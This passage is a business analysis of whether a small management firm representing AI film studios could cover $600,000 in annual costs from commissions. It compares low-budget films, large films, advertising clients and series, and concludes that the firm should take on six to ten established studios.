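Suppose a small management firm spends $600,000 a year on two experienced people, an assistant, an office and travel. It takes a 10% commission on each client's studio fee, which is the part of a film's budget that the AI studio keeps for its own work after paying everyone else.

| Film's budget | Client's studio fee | Manager's commission | Films needed each year |
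|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 10%, or $50,000 | $5,000 | 120 |
| $3 million | 10%, or $300,000 | $30,000 | 20 |
| $10 million | 10%, or $1 million | $100,000 | 6 |
| $70 million | 5%, or $3.5 million | $350,000 | 2 |

The firm can't support itself on commissions from films that cost $500,000. If Staircase Studios AI finished 30 projects in three years, the faster end of its plan, it would make ten a year and pay a manager $50,000 annually. The firm would need 12 clients that productive, and Staircase has been much slower so far. Even with a 15% commission, the firm would still need 80 films a year.

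This complicates the case for Collage, because small studios need introductions most. If AI makes films much cheaper, a manager's percentage of each film will be worth less, but a meeting with a streamer will take about as much of the manager's time for a $500,000 film as for a $70 million one.

Income from two $70 million films would cover the firm's costs with $100,000 to spare. But very few AI studios can make a film that size, and those that can tend to have someone like Doug Liman, who already knows the buyers. Depending on two films is also risky, because if one falls through, the firm earns only $350,000 and ends the year with a $250,000 loss.

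Advertising looks more promising as a source of regular income. Six clients that each earned $1 million a year from commercials would pay a total of $600,000 at 10% of revenue. But if their profit before commission were only a fifth of revenue, the commission would take half of it, and they would probably refuse. At 5%, the firm would need 12 such clients to earn the same amount, which is a lot for two people to look after properly.

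Series are better than single films because one sale can pay several times. With a 10% studio fee, eight episodes at $1 million each would earn the studio $800,000 and the manager $80,000. A second season would earn him another $80,000 if his contract still covered it, and he wouldn't have to find a new buyer.

A firm with these costs should therefore probably look for roughly six to ten AI studios that already have steady work and at least one idea that could become a series. It could take on one or two very small studios in exchange for equity, as long as the others brought in enough to cover its costs. It would also need enough money to last its first couple of years, since even a quick sale can take months to produce a commission. Lambert may be able to provide that money if he is the media investor he appears to be, but how much he has put into Collage isn't known.
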